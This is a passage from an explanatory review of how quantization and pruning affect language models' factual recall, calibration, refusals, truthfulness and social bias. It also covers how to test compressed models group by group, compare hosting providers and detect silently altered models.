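|---|---|---|
| 4 bits (GPTQ, AWQ or OmniQuant) | within 5.3 of zero | within 5.3 of zero |
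| Half the weights removed, scattered | +16.5 to +28.4 | −13.8 to −1.3 |
| 2:4 or 4:8 pattern | +22.7 to +39.5 | −14.4 to −3.6 |

The gap between rare and common facts widens from mild quantization to heavier pruning, then usually narrows under the most severe compression, when the model has lost nearly everything. In Gemma compressed with ShortGPT, which deletes whole layers, the gap peaked at 52.7 points and fell to 36.5 when a quarter of the layers were gone.

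Common facts still had the highest accuracy in most usable models. They started about 30 points ahead, so they could lose a larger share of their accuracy and still have the highest. Comparing losses in points would exaggerate the losses on common facts, because they had more points to lose. Retention, the share of original accuracy kept, removes this effect, and common facts still did worse on it.

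But retention is also biased when scores are low, because it counts answers that have newly become right. In this invented example, each group has 100 questions, and compression makes a quarter of the right answers wrong and 2 percent of the wrong answers right.

| Group | Right before | Lost | Gained | Right after | Retention (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 45 | 11.3 | 1.1 | 34.9 | 77 |
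| Rare | 12 | 3.0 | 1.8 | 10.8 | 90 |

The model forgot the same share of each group, yet it appears to retain rare facts better. Wu and colleagues also report a loss rate, which avoids this problem because it counts only right answers that turned wrong. On PopQA, common facts had a higher loss rate than rare facts in 93 of the 105 combinations, so newly right answers cannot fully explain the result.

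Answers that became right after compression can explain much more of the advantage of rare facts on a second test, Head-to-Tail, which has 18,171 questions about films, books, research and general knowledge. Rare facts had higher retention than common ones in 82 combinations, but common facts had the higher loss rate in only 48. In roughly a third of the combinations, the advantage of rare facts therefore seems to come from these newly right answers.

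Lucky guesses may also explain some of the PopQA result. A model can sometimes guess an obscure person's occupation without knowing anything about the person, and such a guess doesn't depend on a stored fact that compression could remove. The safest conclusion is that compression does not reliably erase rare facts first. The result gives no reason to expect rare facts to survive compression, since the models knew few of them to begin with.

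### Confidence in newly wrong answers

Losing a fact does more harm if the model still gives high confidence to its wrong answer. Wu and colleagues measured confidence as the typical probability of the tokens in an answer. They adjusted this number for each model, using a fifth of the questions, to match how often answers with that confidence were right. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B on PopQA, including the median confidence in answers that were right before compression and wrong after it.

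| Version | Right answers lost (%) | Rare | Middling | Common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 22.3 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Wanda, 30% of weights removed | 22.6 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| ShortGPT, 5% of layers removed | 35.0 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.51 |

Even these mild settings made more than a fifth of the right answers wrong. If a product sent every answer with confidence below 0.5 to a human, more than half of the newly wrong answers about common facts would go unreviewed. But the pattern of higher confidence on common facts held in only 55 of the 105 combinations on PopQA and in 78 on Head-to-Tail, so it is not general.

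A well-calibrated model should get 40 percent of its answers wrong when its confidence is 0.6, so that level of confidence is not overconfidence by itself. The usual check is expected calibration error, which sorts answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. This error went down after compression in 100 of the 105 combinations on PopQA, but it is also very small for a model that is almost always wrong and almost never confident. With GPTQ at 2 bits, for example, Llama answered only about 1 percent of the questions correctly and had a median confidence of about 0.03 in the answers it had lost.

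### How many options does the model need?

In conformal prediction, a model returns a set of answers instead of one. The cut-off for including an answer is chosen using questions with known answers, so that the set should contain the right answer in, say, 90 percent of new cases. The less certain the model is, the more answers the set must include to reach that target.

*Does Compression Preserve Uncertainty?* (2026) applies this method to 12 models and five multiple-choice tests. Each cell below gives average accuracy in percent, followed by the average number of options in the set. QuaRot rounds both weights and activations to 4 bits.

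| Version | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 47.1 / 3.09 | 66.3 / 2.45 | 72.5 / 2.17 |
| AWQ, 4-bit weights | 43.2 / 3.19 | 67.6 / 2.53 | 73.2 / 2.18 |
| Wanda, half the weights removed | 31.1 / 3.58 | 43.7 / 2.94 | 66.6 / 2.42 |
| QuaRot | 22.0 / 5.65 | 45.8 / 3.20 | 66.5 / 2.54 |

The set sizes are easier to judge when compared with guessing. Every question has six options, including "I don't know" and "None of the above". A model that guesses among the other four needs 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 options on average, and one that guesses among all six needs 5.4. The rise from 3.09 to 3.58 in the pruned Llama-2-7B is only about half an option, but it leaves the model close to guessing among four.

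Accuracy and set size can move separately. With AWQ at 4 bits, Llama-2-13B's accuracy on HellaSwag rose from 59.6 to 61.2 percent, while its sets grew from 2.83 to 3.13 options. When Wanda removed half the weights of Llama-3.1-8B, its MMLU accuracy fell by 17 points, but its sets grew only from 2.98 to 3.09 options. The right option was often no longer the model's first choice, but a set of about three options still included it.

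In the same benchmark, uncertainty tends to rise suddenly once pruning passes a threshold. This pattern depends on how one builds the sets. The first rule in the next table includes every option whose probability exceeds a cut-off. The second adds options from most to least probable until their total probability reaches a cut-off. The figures are for Llama-3.1-8B, pruned with Wanda, on a reading test.

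| Weights removed | Accuracy (%) | Set size, first rule | Set size, second rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87 | 1.13 | 2.65 |
| 30% | 84 | 1.19 | 2.83 |
| 40% | 81 | 1.41 | 2.71 |
| 50% | 59 | 2.24 | 2.82 |

Only the first rule shows the jump, and accuracy drops at the same point, so an accuracy test would have revealed this threshold too.

A small set can mean that the model has failed rather than become certain. SliceGPT, which removes rows and columns from the weight tables, left Qwen3-8B with an average set size of exactly 1, but the sets contained the right answer only about 13 percent of the time.

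The 90 percent target also applies only to the average over all questions. *Calibration-Preserving Pruning* (2026) warns that a system can meet it and still fail a rare or high-stakes group. If 5 percent of questions come from a group whose sets contain the right answer only half the time, the system still reaches 90 percent overall as long as the other questions reach about 92.1 percent. Because compression changes the probabilities, a cut-off chosen for the dense model no longer guarantees that the compressed model will meet the target.

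### Refusals, truthfulness and privacy

Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, and tests of knowledge don't show whether it still does so after compression. In the reliability part of UNICOMP, von Rad and colleagues ranked 17 compressed models by how much ability they kept and by their scores in six areas. The rankings for truthfulness, robustness and ethics were close to the ranking for ability, with rank correlations between 0.73 and 0.90, where 1 means the same order. The correlations for safety, privacy and fairness were −0.04, 0.33 and 0.36, none statistically significant. The researchers conclude that retained ability does not predict safety, privacy or fairness.

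That conclusion is plausible, but the scores behind it have problems. The safety score averages retention on three tests: refusing harmful requests, answering harmless requests that sound dangerous, and resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, the table shows the combined score and the results on the first two tests, where higher is better.

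| Version | Harmful requests refused (%) | Harmless requests handled well (%) | Safety retention (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 87.0 | 57.0 | – |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 87.1 | 59.5 | 98 |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 88.7 | 62.0 | 84 |
| Wanda, half the weights removed | 77.9 | 61.5 | 101 |
| Wanda, 2:4 pattern | 59.5 | 65.0 | 96 |
| Minitron-Depth | 36.0 | 66.5 | 86 |

With the 2:4 pattern, the model refused far fewer harmful requests, yet its safety retention was 96 percent. It also refused fewer harmless requests, which offset part of the loss.

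GPTQ's low safety retention comes entirely from the jailbreak test, where its score fell from 87 to 37. This result needs a retest before anyone relies on it. The automatic judge's verdict matched a human's on only 8 of 13 sampled jailbreak answers. Also, 13 of the 19 published jailbreak scores are identical, to two decimal places, to a score for refusing harmful requests elsewhere in the same table. The two tests use different prompts, so a copying error seems likely.

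Models that were more damaged by compression generally refused fewer harmful requests. Quantization left refusals almost unchanged in both LLaMA and Qwen, while pruning reduced them, especially in LLaMA. The clear exception is Minitron-Depth, which kept most of its knowledge score but refused only 41 percent as many harmful requests as its teacher. The public version lacks later training, which may explain this loss better than the removal of layers does.

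The privacy score has a different flaw. Part of it averages a model's rate of refusing to reveal information from a collection of company emails with its rate of disclosing that information, as though both were desirable. Separately, the dense LLaMA refused 64 percent of these requests and disclosed information in 11 percent. With the 2:4 pattern, it refused 92 percent and disclosed information in about 1 percent, but its score on questions that test awareness of privacy fell from 65 to 27 percent. A badly damaged model may leak less simply because it no longer retains the emails or can no longer write them out.

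Truthfulness generally fell as models lost knowledge. On four tests of answering from its own knowledge, LLaMA averaged 51.8 percent before compression, 48.0 after quantization with AWQ, and 34.3 after Wanda removed half its weights without a pattern. When Wanda used the 2:4 pattern, the average fell to 13.0. The decline was less consistent on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The original model scored 50.9 percent, and AWQ raised the score to 58.8. With Wanda, the score was 50.6 without a pattern and 1.7 with the 2:4 pattern. *ACE-Compression* (2026) also reports that quantized models mostly stay close to the originals when choosing truthful answers, while sparse models decline more clearly.

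### Social bias, group by group

Wu and colleagues measured bias as the share of examples on which a model scores the stereotypical answer higher than the alternative. One of their tests, WinoBias, uses sentences that link a pronoun to an occupation. When OmniQuant reduced Llama-3.1-8B to 3 bits, the preference for stereotypes rose by about 6 points in sentences with male pronouns and fell by about 4 in those with female pronouns, so the overall change was close to zero. Removing 15 percent of the layers with ShortGPT raised the preference by about 7 points in the male-pronoun sentences and lowered it by about 9 in the female-pronoun sentences.

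Changes for single occupations were larger. After SparseGPT pruned the same model to the 2:4 pattern, the score for female secretaries fell from 71.9 to 18.8 percent, while the overall score fell by only 2.2 points. An even-handed model would score 50 percent, so pruning moved the secretary score further from even-handed, from 22 points above 50 to 31 points below it.

These extreme cases need caution because they are the largest of many comparisons and some groups are tiny. On BBQ, Qwen's score on questions about people with Down's syndrome doubled from 37.5 to 75.0 percent after ShortGPT removed a tenth of its layers. The 95 percent confidence interval for that change runs from −17 to +74 points, so it could be chance. For the secretaries, the interval runs from −78 to −14 points, which excludes zero but is not adjusted for selecting the largest changes.

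The method alone does not predict the direction of the change. When Wanda pruning removed 70 percent of the weights, the overall WinoBias score fell by 12.9 points in Llama and rose by 11.1 in Gemma, although both models had lost most of their usefulness by then.

UNICOMP's combined fairness score does little to settle the matter. LLaMA appears to lose a third of its fairness score with AWQ, but nearly all of that drop comes from a component that von Rad and colleagues label as better when lower and then average as if higher were better. The direction is clearer on CrowS-Pairs, a stereotype test in the same benchmark on which lower scores are better. LLaMA scored 4.6 before compression, 2.9 with AWQ, 26.4 with half its weights removed by Wanda, and 53.5 with the 2:4 pattern. The 2:4 pattern raised Qwen's score far less, from 0.4 to 3.8.

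### When compression seems to reduce harm

Some studies find that compressed models are less toxic, but models can also score as less toxic because they no longer write proper English. *Beyond Perplexity* reports that magnitude pruning brought scores for toxicity and disrespect towards social groups almost to zero in text written by Llama-2 models, because the automatic classifiers rated the broken text as harmless.

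Multiple-choice tests are less affected, because even a damaged model has to pick an answer. On these tests, bias stayed the same or grew under every pruning method except magnitude pruning. The two kinds of test also give different results without compression. Finetuning Llama-2-13B to follow instructions brought its toxicity close to zero, but its bias score on BBQ rose from 7.2 to 8.4.

A model can also look fairer because it follows instructions less well. One UNICOMP test instructs the model to say which social group it prefers. The dense LLaMA always complied and scored zero. After pruning with Wanda's 2:4 pattern, it scored 44, which von Rad and colleagues attribute to its weaker ability to follow instructions. That score helped give the 2:4 model a higher fairness score than the version with half its weights removed without a fixed pattern, even though the 2:4 model was worse at almost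 everything else.

Moderate quantization usually leaves a model fluent, so broken text cannot explain every favourable result. Wu and colleagues cite two 2024 studies, by Hong and colleagues and by Kamal and Talbert, that found better fairness in moderately quantized models. They also cite work that found shifts in opposite directions for different groups and newly amplified stereotypes, including two 2026 studies by Rath and Maliakkal, one on quantization and one on pruning.

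The studies disagree partly because they count different things as bias. Gonçalves and Strubell (2023) found that quantization reduced a model's preference for stereotypical sentences over the alternatives, while Ramesh and colleagues (2023) found that it made models less fair on practical tasks. Both effects can occur in the same model. If rounding blurs the model's probabilities, its preference for stereotypical sentences may weaken, but the same blurring can cause more mistakes on questions about a group that the model already represented poorly.

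## How should a compressed model be chosen and tested when its weaker tasks matter?

The cost of a compressed model's extra errors depends on which requests it gets wrong, which an average score doesn't show. Suppose a company receives 10,000 requests. For 95 percent of them, compression lowers accuracy by 1 point and each error costs $1. For the other 5 percent, it lowers accuracy by 40 points and each error costs $50. Average accuracy falls by about 3 points, but the smaller group accounts for $10,000 of the $10,095 in added error costs.

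| Requests | Number | Accuracy lost (points) | Extra errors | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 9,500 | 1 | 95 | $95 |
| High-stakes | 500 | 40 | 200 | $10,000 |
| All | 10,000 | 2.95 | 295 | $10,095 |

The average loss is about 3 points, but the high-stakes requests account for 99 percent of the added cost. Compression would have to save more than a dollar per request to be worthwhile. If the company used the compressed model only for routine requests, the extra errors would cost about one cent per request.

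### A test plan

A developer can find such a loss by running the dense and compressed models on requests that resemble the product's own. One workable procedure is:

1. List the tasks, languages and groups of users that matter, with each one's share of requests and the cost of an error.
2. Decide the largest acceptable loss for each group before seeing any results, and reject a version that exceeds it in even one group.
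3. Give both models the same questions, with the same prompts, settings and marking rules.
4. Have both models write full answers under the product's real token limit. Record unfinished answers, token counts and response times.
5. For each group, count the answers that changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right.
6. Repeat the test on the exact file, software and host that users will rely on.

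*When Compression Scores Cannot Decide* (Zhang, 2026) also recommends setting rejection thresholds before release, testing safety for the relevant groups and keeping the uncompressed model as a fallback.

Scoring rules can affect measured accuracy more than compression does. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) scored the same GSM8K solutions from an uncompressed model twice, changing only the rule for extracting the final answer. Measured accuracy rose from 23.2 to 56.6 percent.

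Tests need to have the model write full answers, because a compressed model can often pick out a right answer that it no longer produces. The number of tokens in those answers can help explain a drop in accuracy. Pruned reasoning models often write longer answers than the original. But Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, found that the lowest-scoring hosted versions of two open models wrote only about half as many tokens as the company's own copies. A large change in answer length in either direction deserves investigation.

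It also helps to run the dense model twice, because the share of answers that differ between the two runs gives a baseline for judging the compressed model. Kübler and colleagues note that tiny rounding differences can change a model's answers when it runs on different hardware or alongside different requests, even if it always picks the most probable token. They cite work where this changed the accuracy of reasoning models by up to 9 percent.

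### How many questions does each group need?

The two counts of changed answers are enough to test whether a group's loss is real. If b answers went from right to wrong and c went from wrong to right, the test statistic is

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

The next table applies the test to two groups that both lost 4 points of accuracy. The last column gives the chance of a result at least this bad if compression made no real difference. It uses the exact version of the test that Kübler and colleagues recommend, which treats each changed answer as a coin toss.

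| Questions | Answers lost | Answers gained | z | Chance of this result without a real loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 30 | 10 | 3.2 | 0.1% |
| 50 | 3 | 1 | 1.0 | 31% |

With 500 questions, the loss is almost certainly real. With 50, the result is compatible with anything from a gain of about 4 points to a loss of about 12, so a developer who reads it as "no significant loss" may release a badly damaged model.

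Singh therefore reverses the question and asks how many test items it takes to rule out a difference larger than a chosen margin m. If f is the share of answers that change and compression has no true effect on accuracy, the number is

n = 6.18 · f / m²

| Largest loss to rule out (points) | Questions if 8% of answers change | Questions if 20% change |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 198 | 495 |
| 3 | 550 | 1,374 |
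| 2 | 1,237 | 3,092 |

With this many questions, a harmless model has an 80 percent chance of passing a test for losses larger than m. Singh presents the formula as a test of equivalence, which must also rule out gains larger than m. The model would need about 39 percent more questions to have an 80 percent chance of passing both parts, but a company worried only about losses can use the table unchanged.

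The number of questions a test needs depends on how many answers change, and a harder test does not necessarily need more. Singh estimates from a large collection of public results that ruling out a 2-point difference typically takes 2,164 questions on MMLU and 749 on the harder GPQA. GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions, so at the same rate of changed answers it could rule out only differences larger than about 4 points.

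Testing several groups requires even more questions. If a harmless model has an 80 percent chance of passing in each of ten independent groups, it has only an 11 percent chance of passing in all ten. Raising its chance of passing in all ten to 80 percent would take about 2.2 times as many questions per group. A company that can't collect that many may have to accept a wider margin for rare groups or keep sending their requests to the dense model.

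Kübler and colleagues suggest saving effort by removing test questions whose answers compression is unlikely to change. They cut a large multiple-choice test by almost half this way and still kept most of the questions whose answers changed. The shortcut is safer after mild compression, because severe degradation can also change answers that the dense model gave confidently.

Published claims rarely come with this kind of evidence. Singh examined 16 claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original, taken from research papers, model pages and vendors' documentation. None came with a margin of acceptable difference set in advance, or with question-by-question results for the tasks it relied on. *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect* (2026) likewise argues that comparisons of quantized and full-precision models routinely use too few questions. Singh proposes that suppliers report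 the margin, the paired test, the share of changed answers, the required sample size and the individual results, all of which a buyer could reasonably ask for.

### Choosing between compressed versions

A small difference in test scores is a poor reason to choose one compression method over another. Singh compared GPTQ and AWQ at 4 bits on eight combinations of model and test, calibrating both methods on the same passages each time. In five of the eight, calibrating on a different sample from the same body of text changed which method scored higher.

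Fully testing every compressed model takes a lot of computation, so developers often rank the models by a score calculated during compression, such as reconstruction error. Zhang asked when such a score can identify the model that does the least harm to the worst-affected group.

An average score can hide severe damage to one group. Suppose one compressed version causes damage of 4, 0, 0 and 0 to four groups, and another causes 1, 1, 1 and 1. Both average 1, but the worst-affected group suffers four times as much damage under the first. Scoring each group separately reveals this difference, but the score still measures errors inside individual layers, and later layers may amplify one error and cancel another. Zhang proves that two versions can have the same layer measurements in two different situations, yet rank in opposite orders when the complete models run.

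Zhang pruned Llama-3.2-3B in 32 ways, varying the method, sparsity and calibration text, and measured the damage on general text, rare code, rare knowledge and safety-related text. A layer-by-layer score for each group ranked the 32 versions well, and its correlation with the measured damage to the worst group was 0.92. But among SparseGPT versions with the same sparsity, the correlation was only 0.4. This figure is rough because there were just four versions at each sparsity, but it matters because developers need the score to choose between versions of the same size.

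A score can be highly repeatable and still select the worse model. Zhang also tested a score based on the curvature of the loss, and two halves of the data gave nearly the same results. The score predicted that the versions it selected would beat two alternatives by about 16 percent, but when Zhang ran the complete models, the selected versions were 6.0 and 7.7 percent worse. The curvature was measured along a path through possible weight settings, and the pruned models were not on that path.

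Measuring complete models worked better and reduced the rise in the worst group's perplexity by 2.7 to 8.0 percent in three models. But trying many candidates creates a risk of choosing one that scores well by chance. In one test, the best of ten versions looked 4.9 percent better than the reference on the text used to select it but 2.8 percent worse on new text. A developer should therefore set aside some questions for a final check of the chosen version.

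Optimizing directly for the worst group does not always help either. Zhang removed a quarter of the experts from OLMoE, a small mixture-of-experts model, in four rounds. One procedure minimized the average divergence from the original model's probabilities, and another minimized the divergence in the worst group. On new text, the worst group did 32.7 percent worse under the second procedure than under the first. The second procedure had made two groups almost equal, and a small shift in the data then made rare knowledge the worst group.

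Neither procedure beat the REAP method at predicting the actual text. REAP increased the worst group's loss by 0.316, compared with 0.366 and 0.376 for the two procedures, even though the first procedure stayed closer to the original model's probabilities. Most of Zhang's measurements concern text prediction, so a developer would still need to test each group's real tasks.

### Alternatives to heavy compression

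If a version fails in an important group, the simplest remedy is to compress less. In *Broken on Arrival*, Patodiya (2026) tested 305 files from the official library of Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. The seven files that were useless for programming were all low-bit versions of models with at most 4 billion weights. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B solved none of 164 programming tasks at four neighbouring low-bit settings, while its 4-bit version solved 80 percent.

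Better calibration can also restore much of a low-bit model's lost ability. The four failed Qwen files were made without calibration data. When Patodiya added it, the models at three of the four settings solved between 46 and 69 percent of the tasks. They still did worse than the 4-bit version, so 4 bits is the better choice for a developer with enough memory. The failures are hard to predict from the method alone, because the same uncalibrated procedure produced a working version of a smaller model in the same family.

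Quantization is usually safer than pruning half the weights, as von Rad and colleagues' results suggested. Recent tests of commercial hosts support using 4-bit weights for large models. In Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026), three hosts running GLM-5.3 Flash with 4-bit weights scored 97.2 to 104.2 percent of the 8-bit reference on tool calling, hard academic questions and long documents. The margins of error average about 4 points across the index, so small losses remain possible. The three tests also do not cover less common languages.

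Some developers now release models that already use 4 bits for much of the network. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* lists gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K3 among them. The 4-bit version of these models is the original, so a company using one gets most of the memory savings without compressing it further.

A smaller model trained at its final size can outperform a larger pruned one. Von Rad and colleagues found that the dense Qwen3-8B beat the half-pruned Qwen3-14B by 9 points on GSM8K, although the two have about the same number of non-zero weights. The smaller model also needs less memory and computation on ordinary chips. This result covers only one benchmark and one pruning method, and the larger model might have kept more factual knowledge, so the smaller model should go through the same group-by-group test.

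Narrowing the product's scope works well if the product can enforce the limit. Li and colleagues showed with school mathematics that calibrating on text from a single task can preserve performance on that task even after heavy expert pruning. However, the model may then fail badly at other tasks. A product built on such a model needs to filter out other requests or offer only a fixed set of functions, like those Apple recommends for its on-device model.

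Sending difficult requests to the dense model protects the weak groups directly. If the compressed model costs half as much to run, sending 5 percent of requests to the dense model raises the average running cost only from 50 to 52.5 percent of the original. The hard part is recognising those requests. In the opening example, if the system missed one high-stakes request in five, the extra errors would still cost $2,000, about 21 times as much as those on all the routine requests.

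Rules based on the request, such as its language or whether it involves a tool, are a safer way to decide what to send to the dense model than the compressed model's confidence, which can be high even for answers that compression made wrong. This requires access to both models, so a phone with little memory would have to send the difficult requests to a server.

### Checking the file that users download

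A developer's published scores usually describe one version of a model, while users run files that somebody else has converted. Patodiya found no record of functional tests in the registries examined. A check for corrupted files would not have caught the failures either. Patodiya rebuilt five of the failed files from the original weights and got exactly the same numbers, so the files had been converted as intended and still did not work.

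Patodiya's brief test would have caught all seven. It consists of 15 easy programming tasks and takes about 30 seconds of generation per file. None of the 66 sampled files that passed was useless on a larger set of tasks. However, a file can pass with as little as 60 percent of the score of a high-precision version. The test is a good first filter for broken files, but it can't detect moderate losses or damage to abilities other than programming.

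Comparing a compressed file with a high-precision file from the same registry may also not reveal a fault that both share. All 12 versions of DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B did badly, including the 16-bit one, which solved 16 of 164 tasks (about 10 percent). The model's developers had reported 65.2 percent on an easier version of the test. The files lacked a setting that controls how text is split into tokens, but other models without it worked normally, so Patodiya does not conclude that this was the cause. A developer should compare at least one result with the score published by the model's original developers.

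### Differences between hosts

Many companies pay a host to run an open model instead of running it themselves. Artificial Analysis compares hosts by running the official weights on its own machines and giving its copies and the hosted versions the same tests. In October and early November 2026, 24 of 103 hosted versions of six models scored significantly below its copies.

| Model | Problem at the host | Test | Reference (%) | Host (%) |
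|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | Answers cut off at 16,384 tokens | Hard academic questions | 63.6 | 7.6 |
| GLM-5.3 | Repetitive loops | Hard academic questions | 63.6 | 19.6 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | About 30% less reasoning (two hosts) | Hard academic questions | 55.4 | 48.4 and 48.6 |
| Muse Spark Open | Numbers in place of text in tool calls (two hosts) | Tool calling | 59.1 | 49.9 and 50.7 |

Most of the causes that Artificial Analysis identified were faults of this kind in how hosts run a model, so a company that compresses its own model and blames every loss on compression could fix the wrong thing. The damage is again uneven, since the two Muse Spark hosts scored within 2 points of the reference on the other tests.

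Price is a poor guide to quality. In Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*, CoreWeave cost the least, about 7 cents per task, and matched the reference. Google Vertex cost 21 cents per task and scored 78 percent of the reference.

Hosts of the same model can also be weak at different tasks. *So you want to use OpenRouter?* (Moustafa, 2026) reports results from OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many hosts. The table shows three hosts of DeepSeek V4 Flash.

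| Host | Science questions (%) | Tool calling (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 90.2 | 81.3 |
| Sail Research | 70.8 | 75.2 |
| DigitalOcean | 75.3 | 58.4 |

Sail Research lost much more on science questions than on tool calling, while DigitalOcean lost heavily on both. OpenRouter can send a request to any of about 20 companies, so a developer who tests one host should make sure the product's requests go to that host.

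Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, began checking the companies that host them after users complained about tool calling. Its *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends each host 4,000 requests. It measures whether the host's model calls a tool when Moonshot's own service does, and whether the calls follow the required format. In November 2025, several hosts of one Kimi K2 version formatted all their calls correctly, while Together formatted 72 percent correctly. Nebius formatted 84 percent correctly, but its score for calling tools at the right times was 51 percent, below the 80 percent that Moonshot considers acceptable.

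A host that handles one model well may not handle the next one well. DeepInfra formatted every call correctly with that version of Kimi K2 but only 87 percent with Kimi K2 Thinking, tested on the same day. Software can also cause errors without any compression. The widely used program vLLM scored 76 percent on the first model, and vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* advises using Kimi versions with updated chat templates, the rules for turning a conversation into text for the model. Moonshot sells access to Kimi and uses its own service as the standard, so it has an interest in the comparison, but it has published half the test requests, which anyone can rerun.

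Moonshot later expanded the check to six tests. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains that one uses competition mathematics with answers of up to 98,304 tokens because short tests can miss damage from quantization and memory errors. The full check took about 15 hours on two servers with eight chips each. Moonshot also gives hosts early access to new models so they can find faults before customers do.

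### Detecting a changed model

A host may also quantize or replace a model without telling its customers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a way to detect this from the text alone. A customer collects several answers to each prompt from the host and from a trusted copy, then counts how many positions in each pair of answers contain the same token. The distance between the two models is

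average match within the trusted answers + average match within the host's answers − 2 × average match between the two sets

If answers match in an average of 20 token positions both within each source and between the two sources, the distance is zero. If answers from the same source match in 20 positions on average but answers from different sources match in only 17, the distance is 6. The customer then checks whether chance could explain a distance that large.

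With about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test typically detected 77 percent of altered models. In summer 2024, it flagged 11 of 31 hosted Llama models, for less than a dollar each. A flag means the host's answers differ from the original model's and may or may not be worse, so the customer still needs to test the tasks that matter.

Detection also works better for some models than others. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports that a simple text classifier perfectly distinguished a 4-bit Llama-3-70B from the original, but did little better than chance with the 8-billion-weight model. *DiFR* (2025) tested methods designed to allow for ordinary differences in chips and software. They detected 4-bit quantization but sometimes missed smaller faults, such as a slightly wrong setting for random sampling.

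An honest host can produce different answers simply because it uses other software or number formats, and *Ventor-QTest* (2026) separates such cases from deliberate substitution. Deliberate substitution is harder to catch because, as *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) warns, a dishonest host could recognise benchmark questions and send only those to the genuine model. A company can make this harder by mixing its own unpublished test requests into ordinary traffic.

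Hosts also update their software, so Artificial Analysis treats each result as a dated snapshot. A company should repeat its tests whenever the model, file, software or host changes, and occasionally between changes. It can reduce the work of retesting by storing the dense model's answers to a fixed set of requests and drawing most of those requests from the groups where an error would do the most harm.
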